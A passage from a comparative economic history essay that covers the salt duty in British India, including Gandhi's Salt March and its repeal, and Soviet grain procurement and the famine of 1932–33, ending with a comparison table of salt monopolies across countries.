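| 1931 | 1.56 | A surcharge of a quarter during the Depression |

Critics and ministers described the salt duty very differently. In 1884 petitioners from Chingleput, near Madras, complained that the government charged 32 annas (2 rupees) on 3 annas' worth of salt. The politician Gopal Krishna Gokhale said in 1905 that a duty of 1.5 rupees was 1,600 per cent of the cost of manufacture. When a member of Parliament asked in 1884 whether nine-tenths of the price went to the government, the minister answered with average selling prices. By these figures, printed in Hansard, the duty was 71 per cent of the price in Madras and 51 per cent in Bengal. Both sides could be right because salt cost very little at the works but a good deal to transport.

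### How much less salt people bought

In January 1888 the new finance member, James Westland, raised the duty from 2 rupees to 2.5 without notice. He argued that a warning would only have made dealers rush to clear their salt at the old rate.

The rise allows a rough estimate of how buyers responded. The average selling prices of December 1883, when the duty was 2 rupees, were 2.81 rupees a maund in Madras, 3.13 in the Punjab, 3.75 in Bombay and the North-Western Provinces, and 3.94 in Bengal. Their simple average is 3.48. If sellers passed on the whole increase, the price rose to 3.98, or by about 14 per cent. In February 1889 a member of Parliament said that sales had since fallen by 120 million pounds, which the under-secretary for India, Sir John Gorst, put at about 6 per cent of consumption. The elasticity of demand is then

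e = ln(0.94) / ln(3.98/3.48) = −0.46

which is close to the figure of about a half for eighteenth-century France. Using the Madras price alone gives −0.38, and the Bengal price gives −0.52.

Gorst rejected the idea that people were eating less salt. According to Hansard, he said that sales fell immediately after the duty increase, that dealers' large stocks sufficiently explained the fall, and that sales recovered in the latter part of 1888. Dealers could sell what they already had before paying the higher duty on more. If Gorst was right, households' true elasticity of demand was close to zero. He also told Parliament that the government would withdraw the increase at the earliest opportunity, which gave dealers another reason to keep their stocks low.

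But consumption had been growing by 2.7 per cent a year since 1882. If the 6 per cent fall is from one full year to the next, sales were nearly 9 per cent below trend and the elasticity was about 0.65, without allowing for stocks.

The cuts of 1903 to 1907 provide a second test. They lowered the duty by 1.5 rupees, and a member of the Assembly later reported that consumption rose by 25 per cent between 1903 and 1908. If the cost of salt before duty had not changed since 1883, this also gives an elasticity of about 0.47. But ordinary growth alone would have raised consumption by some 14 per cent over those five years, and allowing for it reduces the estimate to about 0.2.

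These results vary too much to settle on one figure, but all of them are below 1, so a higher duty would bring in more money. In 1888, raising the duty by 25 per cent would have increased receipts by about 17 per cent, even with 6 per cent less salt taxed. The treasury could therefore rely on the salt duty when it needed more revenue.

### The Viceroy overrides the Assembly

Reforms in 1919 gave India a central legislature made up of a mostly elected Legislative Assembly and a smaller Council of State. In March 1922 the finance member, Sir Malcolm Hailey, faced a fourth consecutive deficit and proposed doubling the salt duty to 2.5 rupees. He could have used an executive order, but he put the increase in the annual finance bill. The Assembly rejected the increase by 68 votes to 32, and the government accepted the result.

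*Historical Origin of the Salt Tax*, a memorandum, collects the debates of 1922 and 1923. Hailey said the increase came to 3 annas (three-sixteenths of a rupee) a head each year. His colleague C. A. Innes calculated that a family of four would pay one pie, the smallest Indian coin, every two and a half days. N. M. Joshi, who represented labour, replied that the average Indian might have 40 rupees a year, which was too little to live on, and that the tax fell on him whatever he earned.

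Three annas is about half of one per cent of 40 rupees. Joshi's argument about health was weaker. He said a person needed at least 20 pounds of salt a year and Indians consumed only 12. Twelve pounds a year is 15 grams a day, about twelve times the upper end of WHO's estimate of the minimum the body needs. An official committee on taxation later found no reliable evidence that Indians were short of salt, though it conceded that the duty might be a hardship for the very poorest.

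Other members asked why India needed the money. Military spending had risen from 292 million rupees in 1913–14 to 723 million in 1922–23, and several wanted the government to cut the army before it raised the salt duty. When Hailey's successor, Sir Basil Blackett, proposed the same increase in March 1923, he expected it to raise 45 million rupees, about 7 per cent of that year's military budget.

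On 20 March the Assembly rejected a compromise rate of 2 rupees by 55 votes to 48, and then the full rate of 2.5 rupees by 59 to 44. Three days later the Council of State restored the increase by 28 votes to 10, but the Assembly rejected it again by 58 to 47. On 29 March the Viceroy, Lord Reading, certified the bill, using a power that let him enact a measure without the Assembly's consent if he judged it essential to the interests of British India.

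Reading argued that five years of deficits had damaged India's credit and that the legislature had agreed on no other way to close the gap. He added that a mill labourer spent 56 per cent of his income on food, and only 0.4 per cent of that on salt. On those figures, salt took about 0.2 per cent of his income. A farm labourer earned less and probably spent a larger share on salt, but even several times that share would have been a small burden.

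The lasting objection was political. Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, told the House of Commons that the significance of the doubled duty was "not so much financial as political". Several members of the Assembly resigned in protest, and their voters re-elected them. The Viceroy, Lord Reading, also refused to call a special session to ask the King to disallow the tax, according to the Manawatu Times' *Salt Tax* (1923). The following year the Assembly cut the duty back to 1.25 rupees, and Reading accepted. But the episode had shown that Indians could be made to pay a tax even after their elected representatives had voted against it three times in a week.

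### How heavy the tax was in 1930

By 1930 the salt duty cost the average Indian between 4 and 4.5 pence a year, according to Hansard (1930). That was about a quarter of a rupee, or some 0.6 per cent of Joshi's 40 rupees. Households in the French high-tax region had paid about ten times that share of their wages. The Indian average includes the duty on salt for cattle, fish curing and industry, so poor families probably paid less than the average per person, but more as a proportion of their income.

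By the late 1920s the salt tax provided a smaller share of government revenue than at the end of the East India Company's rule, when it supplied nearly 10 per cent. It brought in 66 to 76 million rupees a year, about 5 per cent of the 1,396 million the central government had expected to raise in 1922–23.

| Year | Salt Department receipts (million rupees) | Expenses | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–27 | 67.0 | 12.0 | 55.0 |
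| 1927–28 | 66.3 | 12.7 | 53.7 |
| 1928–29 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 63.7 |

The salt department spent between 16 and 19 per cent of its revenue, whereas customs officers spent less than 2 per cent. The comparison is unfair to the salt officers, because their expenses included making the government's own salt as well as guarding the works. *Defiance of Salt Tax*, an essay on a website about Gandhi, puts the salt revenue at £25 million, but the highest figure in the table is £5.7 million at the exchange rate of the time.

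### Why Gandhi chose a light tax

In December 1929 the Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, declared complete independence its goal and prepared for civil disobedience, leaving Mohandas Gandhi to choose the method. On 2 March 1930 he wrote to Lord Irwin, who had succeeded Reading as Viceroy in 1926, and offered to call off the campaign if the government dealt with a list of grievances. These included the land tax, the cost of the army and civil service, and the Viceroy's own salary, which was more than five thousand times the average Indian income. If the government did not act, he and his companions would begin to break the salt laws on 11 March. Gandhi (1930), in *Letter to Lord Irwin*, called the salt tax "the most iniquitous of all from the poor man's standpoint". He wrote that the independence movement was mainly for the poorest, so it would begin by opposing this tax.

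Jawaharlal Nehru, the president of Congress, later recalled that Gandhi's plan bewildered him and others, who could not see how common salt fitted into a national struggle. Vallabhbhai Patel, who had led a successful protest against the land tax at Bardoli in 1928, would have preferred to have farmers stop paying that tax. Irwin was not very worried about a campaign over salt. UCLA's *Dandi March* supposes that the plan must have struck him as bizarre.

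Those who doubted the choice of salt could reasonably say that the land tax was a far heavier burden, but refusing to pay it was also much more dangerous because the government could seize and sell a farmer's land. A campaign against the land tax could easily have spread to landlords' rents, setting Congress's richer supporters against its poorer ones. A person who made illegal salt risked a fine or a few months in prison, and no Indian landlord or mill owner would lose anything if the duty were abolished. Emory University's *The Salt Tax* reports the historian Judith Brown's similar view that the choice was ingenious because peasants and aristocrats alike understood the need for salt, and the issue could rouse a mass following without alienating the moderates in Congress.

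Gandhi had objected to the tax since the 1890s, so tactics were probably not his only motive. In an extract reprinted by The Hindu, he ranks salt next to air and water among the necessities of life and calls the duty a "most inhuman poll tax". The duty did work much like a head tax, but "inhuman" is harder to defend for a charge of a quarter of a rupee a year. His case depended less on the size of the tax, though, than on whether a government Indians had not chosen had any right to tax them, and the certification of 1923 had made salt the obvious example.

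The duty was so low that breaking the law saved little money. A villager who made 5 kilos of salt avoided less than 3 annas in duty but had to find the fuel and spend the time. Unlike the French smugglers, who carried salt at night for a profit, Gandhi's followers broke the law in daylight and hoped the police would arrest them.

### From Sabarmati to Dharasana

Reginald Reynolds, a young Englishman who lived at Gandhi's ashram, or religious community, delivered the letter. Irwin's secretary replied that the Viceroy regretted the plan to break the law. On 12 March Gandhi set out from the ashram at Sabarmati, near Ahmedabad, with 78 of its residents, to walk about 240 miles to Dandi on the coast. He stopped to speak in villages and urged local officials to resign, while reporters and film crews followed. The government did not arrest him during the march because it feared that an arrest would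 help him more than the march did.

Gandhi reached Dandi on 5 April. The next morning, after prayers, he picked up a lump of salty mud from the shore, and people all along the coast began to boil seawater or scrape up salt. In the south, Chakravarti Rajagopalachari led a march to Vedaranyam and made salt there on 30 April. Inland, where there was little salt to collect, Congress volunteers sold packets of illegal salt or boiled salty earth in public, often producing only a few spoonfuls of unpalatable salt.

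On 4 May Gandhi wrote to Irwin again, saying he intended to march to the salt works at Dharasana, about 40 kilometres south of Dandi, and demand possession of them. The government called the works private property, but Gandhi (1930), in *Second Letter to Lord Irwin*, replied that nobody could remove a pinch of salt from them without official permission. He told Irwin that the government could stop the raid by repealing the tax, arresting him and his party, or beating the volunteers until no more came forward. Police arrested him that night, and the government held him without trial.

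The poet Sarojini Naidu took over as leader. On 21 May the volunteers walked towards the works in columns, and policemen struck them down with steel-tipped sticks. The volunteers did not fight back, and as each column fell, another walked forward. Two volunteers died. Webb Miller, an American reporter, counted 320 injured men in a makeshift hospital, and newspapers around the world printed his account.

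More than 60,000 people went to prison during the campaign. Many of them had never made salt, because by the summer the movement had spread to boycotting foreign cloth, picketing liquor shops, breaking forest laws and, in some districts, refusing to pay land tax. The monsoon, which began in June, also made it much harder to evaporate brine. The total therefore reflects support for the whole movement, not only anger about salt.

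### What it cost the treasury

The campaign had almost no visible effect on salt revenue. Receipts were about 67 million rupees in 1929–30, which ended just before Gandhi reached the sea, and 68 million in 1930–31. They had been higher in 1928–29, but most of the decline came before anyone broke the salt laws.

Only salt-making on a very large scale could have noticeably reduced receipts from the duty. At 1.25 rupees a maund, 68 million rupees is the duty on about 54 million maunds, or 2 million tonnes. To reduce receipts by 1 per cent, protesters would have had to replace some 20,000 tonnes of taxed salt, equivalent to two million people each making 10 kilos. The official figures could hide a small loss, because the government sold some salt on credit and collected part of the money later. But a large loss would have appeared in 1931–32, and receipts rose that year to about 87 million rupees.

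Salt receipts rose because the government had increased the duty. In the autumn of 1931, a little over a year after the largest protest in the tax's history, the government again turned to salt for extra revenue. The Depression was cutting its other income, so it added a surcharge of a quarter to the salt duty and other taxes. The *Salt (Additional Import Duty) Act, 1931* had already placed an extra charge on imported salt. Receipts passed 100 million rupees in 1932–33.

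### The Gandhi–Irwin Pact

Irwin released Gandhi in January 1931, and the two men reached an agreement on 5 March. Congress suspended civil disobedience and agreed to attend a conference in London on India's constitution. The government released prisoners who had not committed violence. It said it could not substantially change the salt law in the existing financial conditions. But where salt could be collected or made, it would let people in adjoining villages do so for their own use or to sell within those villages, though not to anyone outside.

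This helped some of the poorest people on the coast, who no longer risked prison for scraping up salt. The great majority lived too far from a source of salt to benefit and still paid the duty. The ban on outside sales protected the revenue by keeping untaxed salt out of the wider market. According to the agreement, such arrangements already existed in certain places, so the government mostly extended an earlier concession.

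Historians disagree about whether the pact was a defeat. Sumit Sarkar argued in the 1970s that Gandhi settled while the movement was still strong in the countryside, partly because Indian businessmen wanted an end to the disruption. Bipan Chandra saw the pact as a truce within a long struggle, since no mass movement can keep its members in prison indefinitely. He also stressed that ordinary Indians saw the government forced to treat Gandhi as an equal. Brown gives more weight to uneven participation, with most Muslims staying away in many provinces, and to how Congress gained organisation and prestige but few constitutional concessions.

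Part of the dispute is about how strong the movement was by early 1931, which varied by region. Arrests had passed their peak in many places, but falling crop prices were making farmers more willing to withhold rent and land tax. To support Sarkar's argument, historians would also need to show that businessmen changed Gandhi's mind, which is harder than showing that they wanted peace.

The salt duty stayed in force for another sixteen years. Gandhi had made repeal his first demand in May 1930, but the duty was higher at the end of 1931 than when he set out. The conference in London produced nothing that Congress wanted, and civil disobedience resumed in January 1932. The stronger argument for the campaign is that it drew in large numbers of people who had never taken part in politics and embarrassed the British abroad. It is much harder to say how far it hastened independence in 1947, because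 the Second World War also greatly weakened British rule.

### Repeal and the debate of 1949

On 6 April 1946, sixteen years to the day after he broke the salt law at Dandi, Gandhi asked the finance member, Sir Archibald Rowlands, to abolish the duty. Rowlands issued the order, but the Viceroy, Lord Wavell, vetoed it. That September Nehru came to head an interim government of Indian ministers. Its finance member, Liaquat Ali Khan, ended the duty in March 1947, five months before independence. Accounts that date the repeal to 1946 probably count from the formation of Nehru's government.

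In August 1949 the Constituent Assembly, which was drafting independent India's constitution, considered a clause that would have barred the central government from ever taxing salt (Constituent Assembly of India, 1949). Mahavir Tyagi, who had taken part in the protests of 1930, proposed deleting it. He still opposed the tax but did not want to bind later parliaments, which might need a duty on foreign salt to protect Indian producers. He said the country had already given up 90 million rupees a year for the principle. Raj Bahadur wanted to keep the clause as a tribute to Gandhi, who had been assassinated the year before.

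Others said that repeal had not helped the poor. B. Das recalled paying one anna for a seer of salt (just under a kilo) under the duty and said that it now cost five or six. Naziruddin Ahmad argued that a saving of 3 annas a head each year was too small to reach the consumer, so salt dealers had kept it. Dealers may well have kept some of it, but Das's prices do not prove this. Repeal could have lowered the price by at most the duty, about 0.6 annas a seer, so a rise of four or five annas must have had other causes. These included wartime inflation and partition, which left the Punjab's salt mines in Pakistan.

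The Constituent Assembly of India's *Constituent Assembly Debates* (1949) show that members reopened the question three days later so that Nehru could speak before the vote. The finished constitution does not ban salt duties. A small levy on producers had survived repeal, and the *Salt Cess Act, 1953* (1953) gave it parliamentary authority. The levy was 2 annas a maund on salt from private works and 3.5 annas on salt from the government's own. Most of the money paid for the government's salt organisation.

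## Grain procurement and famine in the Soviet Union, 1928–1934

From 1928 the Soviet government took grain from the peasants who grew it, at a price it set, and sold much of it as bread in the towns. Grain supplied about two-thirds of a peasant's calories, according to *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024), so a family that had to deliver too much of its harvest had little else to live on. The salt taxes of China, France and India, by contrast, took money from people who could still eat.

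### Stalin's "tribute"

The Bolsheviks, who took power in 1917, seized grain during the civil war that followed. Peasants sowed less, and the famine of 1921 killed about five million people. That year the government gave up requisitioning and let peasants sell their grain again.

By 1927 peasants were selling too little grain to feed the towns. The country needed about 11.2 million tonnes from them a year, but officials bought only 10.3 million from the 1927 harvest and 9.3 million from the next, according to Manning (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of "the Extraordinary Measures," January-June, 1928*. Stalin (1928), in *On the Grain Front*, blamed slow growth in the amount farms produced for sale. Police reports from the countryside instead cited a recent cut in the state's grain price, a shortage of manufactured goods, and peasants holding on to their grain in the hope that the price would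 rise. In December 1927 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, declared a price rise "intolerable" and banned further discussion of it.

On 9 July 1928 Stalin (1928) told the party's Central Committee that peasants, besides paying ordinary taxes, paid too much for factory goods and received too little for their crops. He called this "something in the nature of a 'tribute,' of a supertax", which the state had to levy for the time being to build industry. Britain, he said, had paid for its factories partly from its colonies, and Germany partly from the indemnity it took from France in 1871. The Soviet Union would not plunder other countries or accept "enslaving" foreign loans, so the money had to come from its own workers and peasants.

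Some members of the committee wanted a grain price that covered the cost of production. Stalin replied that closing the gap at once would slow industrialisation. He said the peasants could bear the burden because it would shrink every year and their living standards were rising. He also said that a socialist state could not exploit peasants, but this was true only under his definition of exploitation.

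A low grain price is harder to enforce than a high salt price, because peasants can respond by eating their grain, feeding it to their animals or sowing less. The state therefore needed a way to make them sell.

### From arrests to compulsory delivery

In December 1927 Stalin told a party congress that it was unrealistic to deal with the kulaks, as the party called richer peasants, by police measures alone. Within weeks he headed a commission that demanded police measures. On 4 January 1928 the political police, the OGPU, ordered the arrest of the largest private grain dealers, and within days it extended the arrests to kulaks. On 6 January the party leadership threatened to dismiss local officials who did not improve collections within a week.

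Courts could now jail peasants for a year and confiscate their property if they refused to sell. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Grain procurement*, the state gave a quarter of the grain it obtained this way to the rural poor to win their support. In Ukraine it paid 7 rubles for 100 kilos of wheat in 1927–28, when the free-market price was 11, and 8.30 the following year, when the market price was 26. Measured against the market price, the hidden tax on a delivery rose from 36 to 68 per cent. These percentages overstate the peasants' loss, because the state's purchases and arrests had made grain scarce on the free market and so raised its price there.

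Officials took about 13 per cent of the 1928 harvest and 22 per cent of the slightly smaller harvest of 1929. Late that year the government began to force peasants into collective farms, which pooled their land and animals. It exiled roughly two million people as kulaks. Collective farms made collection easier because officials could take grain from one threshing floor instead of searching dozens of barns.

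*Soviet Agricultural Reorganization and the Bread-Grain Situation*, a 1937 study from Stanford University's Food Research Institute, concludes that the reorganisation increased the state's control of the crop much more than the size of the crop. Collective farms signed contracts to deliver part of their harvest, but in practice the contracts bound only the farms. A farm that met its quota early often received a second one, because local officials took prompt delivery as a sign that the first had been too low. Farms that worked harder therefore had little reason to expect more food. The study estimates that the state took a third of the country's grain in 1931, and 80 per cent or more in many parts of Ukraine.

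### What the state paid for wheat and charged for flour

The state collected much of its gain when it sold the food, mainly through the turnover tax, which it added to the price of goods on their way to the shops. Dunayevskaya, a Marxist critic of Stalin who wrote in the early 1940s, calculated that 75 kopecks of every ruble a worker paid for a kilo of black bread went to this tax, and the other 25 covered the grain, milling, baking and delivery.

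According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine, in 1953, the year Stalin died, the state paid 10 kopecks for a kilo of wheat and charged 5 rubles for a kilo of flour. If 100 kilos of wheat make 75 kilos of flour, the state paid 10 rubles for wheat that it sold as flour for 375 rubles.

| | Rubles |
|---|---|
| Paid to the farm for 100 kilos of wheat | 10 |
| Received for 75 kilos of flour | 375 |
| Difference | 365 |

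The farm received 2.7 per cent of the final price, about the same as production's share of the price of salt under the French gabelle. Some of the 365 rubles paid for milling and transport, and the flour may have been a better grade than most people bought, so the tax was smaller than the whole difference, though still very large.

The calculation cannot simply be applied to 1932, because the state then sold bread at several prices, including a lower one for people with ration cards. But the farm price changed little, from 8.30 rubles for 100 kilos in 1928–29 to 9.42 in 1939 and 10 in 1953. Stalin had promised in 1928 that the gap would narrow from year to year.

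### The revolt of 1930

The OGPU counted 2,581 incidents of peasant unrest in 1928 and 12,763 in 1929, including arson, attacks on officials and illegal meetings. The tsarist police had counted 3,228 in 1905, a year of revolution. In 1930 the OGPU recorded 13,754 mass disorders and 13,794 acts it called terrorism, most of them in the first five months. *Peasant Rebels Under Stalin* (Viola 1999) describes a virtual civil war between the state and the peasantry.

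The counts of unrest come from the police. *The Banality of Craziness*, a review of a published collection of documents on collectivisation, reports Viola's warning that the police emphasised class struggle and played down problems for which they were responsible. She still regards the files as extremely valuable because they record what local organisations did and include attempts to capture what people thought. The categories also changed, so the 1930 figures do not show exactly how much unrest had grown since 1929.

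Ukraine saw some of the worst unrest. In March 1930 alone, ten Ukrainian districts had 1,058 mass protests, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Stalin crushed the Euromaidan of 1930*. Shepetivka, near the Polish border, had 251. In one rural area, groups of about thirty villagers grew to two or three hundred within days.

In March 1930 Stalin published an article called "Dizzy with Success", which blamed local officials for excesses and called a halt to the collectivization campaign. Peasants left the collective farms, and the share of households that belonged to one fell from more than half to less than a quarter by the summer. Stalin probably acted when he did because spring sowing was only weeks away and a countryside in revolt might not have planted a crop.

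The retreat was brief, and it eased collectivization more than grain procurement. Officials took a third of Ukraine's harvest that autumn. By the summer of 1932 they had brought more than 60 per cent of Soviet rural households back into collective farms, and almost 70 per cent in Ukraine.

### Why resistance failed in 1932–33

The state reduced its demands on Ukraine as harvests shrank, but the harvests fell faster. Markevich and colleagues give these figures in millions of tonnes.

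| Harvest | Grain produced in Ukraine | Taken by the state | Share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

After the 1931 collections, hungry villagers ate part of their seed, which reduced the next crop. They had also lost many of their animals, because peasants had slaughtered or neglected livestock they would have had to hand over, and the collective farms looked after the rest badly. The number of work horses in the Soviet Union fell from 23.6 million in 1929 to 16.2 million in 1932. The livestock losses left the farms short of power for ploughing, and villagers without the animals they would once have eaten in a bad year.

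In 1932 peasants resisted mostly by working less, hiding grain and leaving crops in the fields. The Stanford study reports that they left thousands, perhaps millions, of acres unharvested in Ukraine and the North Caucasus, and that the same people starved that winter. It treats the unharvested land as a sign of how intense the resistance was. Weakness may also explain some of it, since hungry people with few horses could not have brought in the whole crop. Either way, the peasants suffered first, because the state took its share before they could eat.

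The government also punished people who tried to keep grain or look for food elsewhere. A law of 7 August 1932 introduced the death penalty for stealing collective-farm property, including the grain its members had grown. That autumn Stalin sent two of his closest deputies, Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, to Ukraine and the North Caucasus to enforce collection. Teams of activists searched houses and took whatever grain they found, even seed. Officials blacklisted villages that missed their quotas. These villages received no deliveries of goods, could not trade and could have their livestock confiscated.

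Villagers could not easily leave. On 27 December 1932 the government introduced internal passports to keep peasants out of the towns. A directive of 22 January 1933 banned peasants from leaving Ukraine and the North Caucasus for other regions. A French villager had been able to buy smuggled salt from the next province, but people in a blacklisted village had no legal source of food and could not go elsewhere to look for it.

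By then the peasants were much less of a threat to the state than in 1930. Many of their potential leaders were in exile, officials controlled the threshed grain, and starving people rarely organise revolts. The state sent Ukraine 176,200 tonnes of food aid, or about 15 grams per person a day. This was about 4 per cent of the grain it had taken from the 1932 harvest.

### How many people died

Estimates of famine deaths across the Soviet Union range from 5 million to 10.8 million. Davies and Wheatcroft (2004), in *The Years of Hunger*, put the total at 5.5 to 6.5 million, the historian Robert Conquest at 7 million, and a group of Russian demographers at 7.2 to 10.8 million. The estimates differ mainly because officials failed to register many deaths, especially those of infants.

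Demographers estimate that the famine killed 2.6 to 3.9 million people in Ukraine, or 82 to 122 of every 1,000, compared with 15 to 32 of every 1,000 in Russia. Ukrainian politicians have claimed seven to ten million deaths in Ukraine, which Davies and Wheatcroft regard as greatly exaggerated. Kazakhstan lost another 1 to 1.5 million people, most of them ethnic Kazakhs, and this was probably a larger share of its population than Ukraine lost.

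### Did Stalin intend the famine?

Ukrainians call the famine the Holodomor, from words for hunger and death. Ukraine's parliament declared it an act of genocide in 2006, but the Russian parliament stated in 2008 that there was no evidence that it was organised on ethnic grounds. Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) and Anne Applebaum's *Red Famine* (2017) are the best-known books that present it as deliberate terror against Ukraine. Applebaum argues that collectivisation caused a shortage across the Soviet Union, but that Stalin used the decisions of autumn 1932, such as the blacklists and the closed border, against Ukraine in particular.

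Davies and Wheatcroft found no evidence of a programme of genocide. They argue that the harvests of 1931 and 1932 were both poor, largely because of natural conditions but partly because of earlier policy, and that by the spring of 1932 there was an absolute shortage of grain. They object to the phrase "organised famine", used by the Russian historians Viktor Danilov and Ilya Zelenin, because they think a famine that nobody intended cannot have been organised. But they write that Stalin was fully informed of the famine's scale and that his earlier actions were to a considerable extent responsible for it.

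Conquest's position was closer to theirs than many readers had thought. In response to their book, he told them that he held the Bolsheviks responsible for the famine but did not think they had consciously intended it. People who argue that the famine was intentional have often relied on the decrees that restricted movement. Penner (1998) quotes one of them, Petro Dolyna, a survivor who interviewed others in a displaced persons' camp in 1946–47 and concluded that the government had planned everything. The decrees are strong evidence that the government was willing to let people starve in their villages, but weak evidence that it had planned this before the harvest failed.

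No one has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukraine, so much of the dispute concerns when the leaders accepted that people would die and whether they treated Ukrainians worse than other peasants. Historians can still study whom the state took the most grain from and who died.

### Comparing provinces and districts

Markevich and colleagues collected yearly records from nineteen provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, with deaths from 1923 to 1940. The Soviet Union had no death rates by ethnic group, so they used the census of 1926 to calculate each province's share of Ukrainians. They then estimated an equation of this form:

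deaths per head next year = β × (Ukrainian share × famine year) + γ × (grain per head × famine year) + controls + province effect + year effect

The province effect removes permanent differences between provinces, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. If Ukrainians died at a higher rate in the famine than in normal years, β is positive. If people died because their province had grown too little grain, γ is negative.

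β was large and positive. Among provinces with similar weather and urban populations, one made up entirely of Ukrainians would have had 51 more deaths per 1,000 people in 1933 than one with none. γ was not negative, so a province's harvest did not explain its death rate. From this they calculate that famine deaths would have been 92 per cent lower in Ukraine if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people, and 77 per cent lower in the three republics together.

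These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Ukraine counts as a single province in the data, so the calculation could attribute to ethnicity the effects of anything else that was unusual about Ukraine that year. The equation also predicts only 1.5 million famine deaths there, well below the demographers' estimates, probably because officials left many deaths unregistered.

The direction of the result has better support. It holds when Ukraine is left out and when districts within the same province are compared. Other minorities did not die at higher rates than Russians. In the tsarist famine of 1892, provinces with more Ukrainians did not suffer more, so a lasting feature of Ukrainian farming or society is an unlikely explanation. At the Ukrainian-Russian border, death rates were 2.5 to 3.6 percentage points lower on the Russian side, but this gap disappeared once each district's share of Ukrainians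 was taken into account.

They also found that in 1932 the state took a share of the harvest 18 percentage points higher from a wholly Ukrainian province than from one without Ukrainians. The five-year plan published in 1928 had already set higher collection targets for Ukrainian areas than for others with the same production target. They estimate that the unequal collection explains 57 per cent of the famine deaths in Ukraine.

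Their claim that Ukraine grew enough food in 1932 is less secure. They put the need at 0.778 kilos of grain per person a day and the harvest at 0.79 kilos for everyone in Ukraine, but the harvest also had to supply the next year's seed. The Stanford figures for 1931 imply that seed took about a sixth of the Soviet crop, which would leave 0.66 kilos, or 15 per cent less than people needed. If other republics had fed Ukraine's towns, rural Ukrainians would have had about 0.84 kilos after seed. The estimate of need is also generous, because it allows for heavy labour, and people ate some potatoes and milk. Ukraine's margin was thin, but collecting less grain would still have saved a great many lives.

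The study by Markevich and colleagues seriously weakens the view that Ukraine suffered only because it was a major farming region with bad weather, but it does not prove a plan to kill. The 1928 targets assumed much bigger harvests, which would have left people enough to eat even with unequal collections. Markevich and colleagues say that the leaders may have wanted only to punish Ukrainians by leaving them smaller surpluses, and then chose to keep collecting when the harvest failed. Police reports suggest that Ukrainians resisted collectivisation more than others, although the difference is only marginally significant. Officials may have assumed that any Ukrainian village was hiding grain. Even so, they would have been taking food from people because of their ethnicity, and by early 1933 they knew that those people were starving.

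### Fixed deliveries after the famine

The government changed the system while the famine was at its worst. A decree of 19 January 1933 replaced the contracts with a set quantity of grain per hectare, 310 kilos in Ukraine, which farms would know before sowing. After also paying in grain for the use of state tractors, a farm could keep the rest of its harvest and sell any surplus at market prices, which in 1933 were 20 to 25 times the state's price. A fixed charge gives farmers a reason to grow more, but it also takes a larger share of a poor harvest.

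Grain production in the Ukrainian areas recovered by 1936, helped by large deliveries of tractors, but the rural population had not recovered by 1939. In 1953, 1958 and 1965, Stalin's successors substantially raised the prices the state paid for grain. Compulsory deliveries continued into the 1980s.

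## What the cases share and where they differ

The Soviet state took far more from households than any salt monopoly did, but it used the same basic method of buying from producers at low prices and selling to consumers at high ones. The table compares the Soviet case with the salt cases and adds two more, Venice's long-lived monopoly and a Russian salt duty that lasted less than two years. The price column shows the taxed price divided by the cost of production, excluding transport. Days of wages assume a working year of 275 days.

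| Case | Price as a multiple of production cost | Share of state revenue | Yearly tax per household, in days of wages | Enforcement | Resistance | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han China, from 117 BCE | No figure | No figure | No figure | Confiscation, fetters | Criticism at court, private ironworks | Lapsed in 88 CE |
| Tang China, 758–907 | 11, later 37 | About half of central revenue in 779 | No figure | Patrols, death penalty | Armed smuggling; a salt dealer's rebellion | Outlived the dynasty |
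| Song and Yuan China, 960–1368 | No figure | No figure | No figure | Exile; salt workers bound to their trade | Smuggling; Zhang Shicheng's revolt | The Ming kept it |
| Qing China, 1644–1911 | No figure | About 10% around 1850 | No figure | Licensed merchants, sales territories | Smuggling, secret societies | A foreign-run salt tax from 1913 |
| Venice, about 1250–1650 | No figure | Up to 30% | No figure | Licensed importers, state warehouses | No large revolt known | Lost importance after 1650 |
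| Russia, 1646–47 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure | Riot in Moscow after its withdrawal | Back as a monopoly in 1705 |
| France, high-tax region | About 30 in the 1780s | 15–20% | 18 on average, 33 for a farm labourer (1665) | Compulsory purchase, special courts, galleys | Smuggling, border clashes, regional revolts | Abolished 1790; a lower tax, 1806–1945 |
| British Bengal, about 1830 | 4 | Nearly 10% in the 1850s | 17 for a labourer | State purchase of all output, customs posts | Smuggling | Replaced by a duty |
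| British India, 1882–1947 | About 12 in 1884 | About 5% in the 1920s | About 2 in 1930 | Licensed works, prison | Open lawbreaking in 1930 | Abolished 1947 |
| Soviet grain, from 1928 | 37 in 1953, wheat to flour | No figure | Not in wages; 46% of Ukraine's 1932 harvest | House searches, blacklists, travel bans | Mass unrest in 1930, hidden grain in 1932 | Fixed quotas from 1933 |

Only France and India have figures for household burden, so any claim about how much salt tax people will bear rests on two countries.

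### What capped the price

The price multiples do not suggest a common ceiling, and they are a poor measure of what families paid. Salt sold for about 30 times its production cost in France and 4 times in Bengal, yet the tax took 17 or 18 days' wages in both. Bengal's salt boilers had to buy fuel, so their salt was expensive even before tax.

The law seldom limited how much these monopolies could charge. When Russia made salt a state monopoly in 1705, it set a minimum price but no maximum and left the rest to provincial governors, according to the mapping study by Davoine and colleagues. Wars raised prices and penalties. The Tang monopoly paid for a civil war, and the French special courts opened as the wars of the Polish and Austrian successions began.

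Cheap salt nearby was the most common limit on how much these states could take. The mapping study finds that Qing China mainly exempted areas where officials could not easily watch the trade or where people actively resisted, much as French kings exempted regions that made their own salt. In British India the limit was partly political, since the elected Assembly cut the duty in 1924. Soviet peasants had neither a cheaper supplier nor an effective vote, so only the harvest limited what officials could take. In 1932 officials took so much that people starved.

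Samuel Adshead, whose comparative history of salt Victor Kiernan reviewed in the London Review of Books, judged the French tax farm much more favourably, calling it "a model piece of privatisation". The farm deserves some of that praise as a way of collecting money in advance, but the crown also had to pay for the fight against smugglers.

### When smuggling turned into revolt

People who could buy smuggled salt had less reason to fight the monopoly. The survey of French conflicts from 1661 to 1789 contains 2,191 events connected with salt smuggling, 26 per cent of its entries, but few, if any, of them threatened the crown.

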